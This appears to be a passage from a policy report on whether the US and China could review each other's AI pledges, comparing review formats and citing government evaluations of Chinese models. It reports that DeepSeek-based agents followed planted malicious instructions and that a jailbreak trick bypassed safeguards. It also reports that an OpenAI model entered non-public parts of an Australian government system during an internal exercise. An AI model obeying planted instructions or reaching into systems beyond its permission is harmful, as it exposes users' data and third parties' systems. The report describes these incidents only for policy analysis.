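The subject probably helped keep the review polite. A tax break for drillers does not threaten anyone's hold on power, and both governments had domestic reasons to want some of these subsidies gone. But the two are not always polite about economic matters, as the trade reviews show, and they fought over subsidies, among other things, at the WTO. One difference is that a Chinese steel subsidy takes business from American steelmakers, while a Chinese subsidy for bus fuel hardly affects Americans except through the climate.

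The format may have mattered as much. At the WTO, neutral staff write the factual report, but each government then makes its own speech, which it can publish at home. The subsidy panels had no such speeches. An American official who wanted to call China reckless would have had to persuade Germany, Indonesia and the OECD to put it in a joint report. Both sides also knew that their reports would come out together, which gave them a reason to be moderate.

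Finally, the reviews were voluntary. The two governments would not have agreed to them if they had expected hostility, so the calm may partly reflect their reasons for agreeing rather than anything the panels did. The UPR and the WTO, by contrast, review members whether or not they are on good terms.

These explanations all predict the same outcome for 2016, which is the only outcome available to test them. To tell the explanations apart, the United States and China would have to go through a similar panel on a more sensitive subject, or in a worse year for their climate diplomacy. The later subsidy reviews do not help because they paired Germany with Mexico and Indonesia with Italy, and neither pair were rivals.

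## What a United States–China review of AI pledges would face

In 2016 the United States and China could review each other's fossil fuel subsidies because both had promised to phase some of them out. On AI, they have agreed to talk, but neither has made a promise specific enough for the other to check.

### What the two governments have agreed

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to stop "nonstate actors" from getting hold of powerful models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

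The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade delegations, also led the AI talks. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced another session for November and a channel for AI-related incidents.

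The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents call for a warning, or what a government should do when it receives one.

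On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary mentioned only the risks and benefits of AI. The second session was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Frudd reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes alongside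 Bessent's, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question, still unanswered in public, of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

The United States and China do not review each other's AI pledges, because neither has made a commitment that the other will examine at fixed intervals. Neither government seems to have proposed such a review, and most researchers who write about the two countries' AI dialogue ask for less. Companies have come closer to one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In September 2026 Trump asked American companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration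 has not said how it will monitor them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

### Reviewing without being asked

Each government already judges the other's AI. The United States does so more systematically, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

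The first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of test questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

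Engineers anywhere can test such claims, but Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that DeepSeek trailed far behind and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A rival can criticize almost any result in this way, by calling a strong model a threat or a weak one a poor product.

CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its measurements. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, although in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive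 than a comparable American one. This finding is more believable than CAISI's criticism because it favors a rival. However, Chinese engineers cannot repeat every test, because CAISI keeps some of its questions private.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. On this measure the American models were more dangerous, but the published comparison did not name them.

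The United States has become more secretive about its own models. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published the results of tests on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. By November 2026, the Associated Press found, the office had a new name, no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year. It had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing American frontier models that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it did not release the text. Without the text, Chinese officials could not check whether American companies were following the framework.

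CAISI's tests are fairly even-handed by the definition of selectivity used for the UPR, because CAISI asks American and Chinese models the same questions. The government is selective in what it publishes and in how its ministers describe it.

Outsiders also know little about safety testing in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those were available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result does not prove that a company did no testing. Without the same count for American companies, readers cannot tell whether 3.6 per cent is unusual.

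### Charges and replies

Many American accusations are not about safety. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

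The committee also warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This may be true, since a developer could hide a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. But if American officials take this view in a review, no test result could clear a Chinese company, so Chinese officials would have little reason to submit any.

In an interview on the day the committee published its report, Bessent described the understanding on military AI, then said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from foreign models, which he had called predominantly Chinese. His claim is inconsistent with American companies' own disclosures. OpenAI, for example, reported that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service.

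Chinese writers and officials often answer by questioning the accuser's motives. When a Chinese magazine translated a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, its preface dismissed the report as hawkish lobbying to suppress China and said it did not represent objective facts. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprints both the translation and the preface. This is discounting, because the preface gives readers a reason to distrust the authors without showing why they would be wrong.

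The magazine nevertheless printed the report's details, including a DeepSeek model's score of 38.6 per cent on a virology test where the human average was 22.6 per cent. The *People's Daily* hardly ever passed on new details when foreigners criticised China over human rights. The case suggests that Chinese censors may treat technical criticism of AI less strictly than criticism over human rights, although the evidence comes from one magazine and a business website, not the party's main newspaper.

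China's government also makes accusations against the United States. On 4 December 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of abusing export controls to create a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The United States had just tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

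Each government's testers also work mostly with those of friendly countries. The United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and six other members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and China did not join. Even friendly countries do not always get access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share theirs with Britain's institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story that ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* summarises.

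### Where the human rights evidence carries over

A careless Chinese AI company can directly harm Americans, whereas no American is directly worse off when Chinese police jail a lawyer. The House committee found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models, so an American company could lose its data if one of those models followed instructions planted by a hacker. American AI could also harm China, since an American AI agent that strays into an Australian government system could as easily stray into a Chinese one.

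Each government therefore has a reason to want the truth about the other's testing, a reason it mostly lacks in the UPR. Reviews by the OECD's bribery group suggest that reviewers with such a stake can be harsh even with allies. A stake should also make a rival's criticism more accurate, because American officials who raise false alarms about Chinese models will be slower to notice a real danger.

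Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials made a similar case for the talks, saying they would give Washington insight into China's AI "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". A Chinese delegate who read that would have reason to say as little as possible, because knowledge that helps a government protect itself from an unsafe model could also help it attack the model's owner.

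Both governments also regard AI as a race, and an accusation can help the accuser whether or not it is true. It may win customers for the accuser's companies, justify tighter controls on chips, or give the accuser an excuse not to keep its own pledge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Anyone who wants American companies to stop waiting for tests could use a report of Chinese cheating to argue that the lead is at risk.

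Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that a review's findings would change many minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people there how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and current policy implied "the larger, the better". She writes that evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind, but people kept saying that China was catching up because they feared losing and trusted any evidence that confirmed their fear. If she is right, an American report that Chinese laboratories had kept every promise would reassure foreign governments more than American officials, who might think its authors naive.

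The statistics on friends and rivals apply less well here. They describe average pairs of governments, and the United States and China are far from average. They also measure how reviewers treat friends and rivals whose conduct is roughly known, while conduct on AI is often unknown because the facts are inside private companies. But reviewers would still probably choose subjects by how much they hurt the reviewed government, and that government would still look for wording it could accept without admitting a fault.

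### Which pledges would be safe

Nobody has tested which AI subjects governments avoid. The table is an inference from Terman and Byun's work and from what officials have said.

| Subject of the pledge | Likely to be | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of testing models | Safe | Describing a method admits no fault, and Bessent has already proposed exchanging them |
| Notices of serious incidents | Safe to promise, sensitive to carry out | Every real notice reveals a failure |
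| Keeping models from helping terrorists make weapons | Safe | An attack would threaten both countries |
| Failures at a named laboratory | Sensitive | They cost a national champion customers and embarrass its government |
| Military use | Sensitive | An honest answer would reveal how the armed forces fight |
| Chips | Sensitive | Both governments see them as a basis of national power |

Most of these subjects are sensitive in a looser sense than Terman and Byun's. Admitting to a skipped test would be very unlikely to bring down either government, but the country could lose money or military advantage.

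Censorship comes closer to the original meaning. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but fairly open in English, Spanish and Arabic. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and put the result beside its security findings. A Chinese official could reject such a report over its political content without discussing the security flaws. China did much the same at the UPR with the American request that combined labour camps with a treaty.

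Military pledges would cause disputes soonest. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, seven weeks before Bessent described the understanding on human control. A Chinese reviewer would surely ask about it. An American reviewer would ask about the Chinese army's use of AI to speed up decisions, which Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors could examine a drone and still not learn whether a person or a program had chosen its target.

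### One breach in three formats

Suppose the United States has pledged that no American company will release a frontier model until government testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A company then releases a model three weeks before the testers finish, and they find nothing alarming. The United States has broken its pledge, even though the model did no harm.

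If only China reviewed the United States, a few officials would raise Larkfield in private. The existing dialogue belongs to the trade talks, so the complaint might come up alongside tariffs and chips, and the Americans would probably suspect a bargaining move, with some reason. When the two governments first discussed AI in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

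The Americans could reply that only nine of 857 Chinese models had safety results published by the day of release. Both delegations would probably avoid military systems, and before a summit each might agree to overlook the other's lapses. If the dispute became public, Washington could dismiss the charge as something Beijing always says. No third government would have heard the evidence, and each side would issue its own account.

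The American and Chinese militaries already run a similar review, going over each year how each side has followed their joint rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the November 2026 meeting, where the two sides reviewed the past year and chose topics for the next. It mentions no finding about any encounter. China cancelled these meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

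Still, in a private review, an American official could admit the three-week delay and fix it without looking weak. China could also press the Americans by telling them that Chinese laboratories would stop waiting for tests, a form of pressure it lacks in human rights reviews.

**An open session of all states.** In a session modelled on the UPR, perhaps a hundred governments would speak for about a minute each. China would name Larkfield, and its friends might repeat the charge. American allies would be more likely to encourage the United States to "continue strengthening" its testing, which would be true but leave out the breach. Many of them depend on American models and would not want to anger the companies or the White House. Developing countries might use their minute to ask for access to AI. Few governments would have a laboratory that could evaluate a model, so most would rely on news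 reports.

Washington could dismiss the finding by pointing to the number of favorable comments, or it could stay away, as it did on both dates set for its latest human rights review. VOA quotes Trump in November 2026 opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so US attendance would be doubtful.

One advantage of an open session over a closed one is that outsiders could compare speakers. If Japan or Germany mentioned the three weeks, American officials could not easily dismiss the criticism as hostility. If a Chinese company had made the same mistake, anyone could check whether China's and America's friends had treated the two cases alike.

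A small panel could include Britain, a friend of the United States, and China, a rival, with a chair from a country on good terms with both, such as Singapore. The members would write one report together, as in the 2016 subsidy reviews.

Britain would be a competent reviewer, since its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of the American office. But the institute can test American models before release only if the companies and the White House let it, and it could lose that access if it wrote a harsh report. If China were under review, it would probably struggle to find a close friend with an institute of similar quality.

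The panel would have to avoid the contents of the tests. Washington has been reluctant to show new models even to Britain, and it would never show Chinese scientists which questions about pathogens a model had answered. It would be right to refuse, because such a list could help someone make a weapon. But the panel could establish the breach without learning anything about the model, by comparing Larkfield's public release date with the date the testers logged when they finished.

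An example with invented numbers shows how much the log matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that governments break 30 per cent of their pledges. A rival and a friend judge each case separately, and the panel can publish only what both will sign. Without the log, the rival alleges a breach in 90 per cent of cases where the pledge was broken and 80 per cent of cases where it was kept, while the friend does so in 30 per cent and 2 per cent. If both see the log, the rival's figures change to 95 and 10 per cent, and the friend's to 80 and 1 per cent.

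| Outcome | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a breach | 9% of cases | 23% of cases |
| Both report no breach | 16% of cases | 63% of cases |
| They disagree | 75% of cases | 14% of cases |
| Chance of a breach if both report one | 88% | More than 99% |
| Chance of a breach if they disagree | 26% | 48% |

Without the log, the panel would fail to agree three times out of four, and the failure would barely change outsiders' original estimate of 30 per cent. With the log, the panel would agree in six cases out of seven. The improvement depends on the guess that documents make both members more honest, which seems reasonable when the question is whether one date comes before another.

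A government with something to hide would therefore try to keep the panel from seeing the log. It could call the log secret, insist on approving the report before publication, or choose an ally that would never sign a finding against it. It could also call the three weeks an administrative delay, and in this case that would be fairly accurate. Of the three formats, the panel would make the breach hardest to deny. But the United States would have to let China help judge an American company, and would be unlikely to agree unless China accepted the same.

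### A modest exchange

Some specialists would not try to judge breaches yet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake an accident for an attack.

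The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that would trade American chips for Chinese safety measures, and considers a broad détente on AI neither realistic nor desirable. But it notes that China has been investing more in AI safety since 2024, so Chinese experts have more to discuss. In China, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and welcomed a more pragmatic dialogue after the May summit.

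The dispute over DeepSeek's V4 Pro is good evidence for starting with methods. CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests and got different answers about whether the model was eight months behind or two, but neither accused the other of lying about scores. If American and Chinese testers agreed on a set of tests, it would at least be clear what a later charge that a laboratory had broken a testing pledge meant. If a government reviews pledges before agreeing on the tests, the other side can reply that the reviewer used the wrong ones.

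An exchange is also easy to keep going because it accuses nobody. That is a weakness too, because both governments could send engineers to compare methods for years while their companies released untested models. The Seoul commitments and the 3.6 per cent figure suggest that promising openness about safety is much easier than publishing results.

### Limits that a rival could check

Others think only binding limits would be worth reviewing. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement. The United States and China have agreed to no such limits. Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects fatal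 mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a change.

Supporters of binding limits can argue that vague pledges encourage point-scoring. If a government promises "responsible" testing, a rival can call its testing irresponsible and the government can deny it. With a pledge that no company will train a model using more than a stated amount of computing power, the dispute would be about whether a company exceeded that amount. A similarly precise rule made the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk hard to defend.

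A numerical rule would not remove politics from the review, however. The trade-off between strength and even-handedness would still apply in full, because governments would have the most reason to protect friends and pursue rivals when a rule could halt an AI programme.

Computing power would also be difficult to count, even though chips are physical objects and large data centres use enough electricity to be conspicuous. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. If the United States cannot keep track of chips that an American company designed, it would struggle to verify a limit on computing power without inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and China would demand the same access in the United States. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting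 such inspections.

Trump has been inconsistent about any limits on AI. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but added that "whoever wins SI wins".
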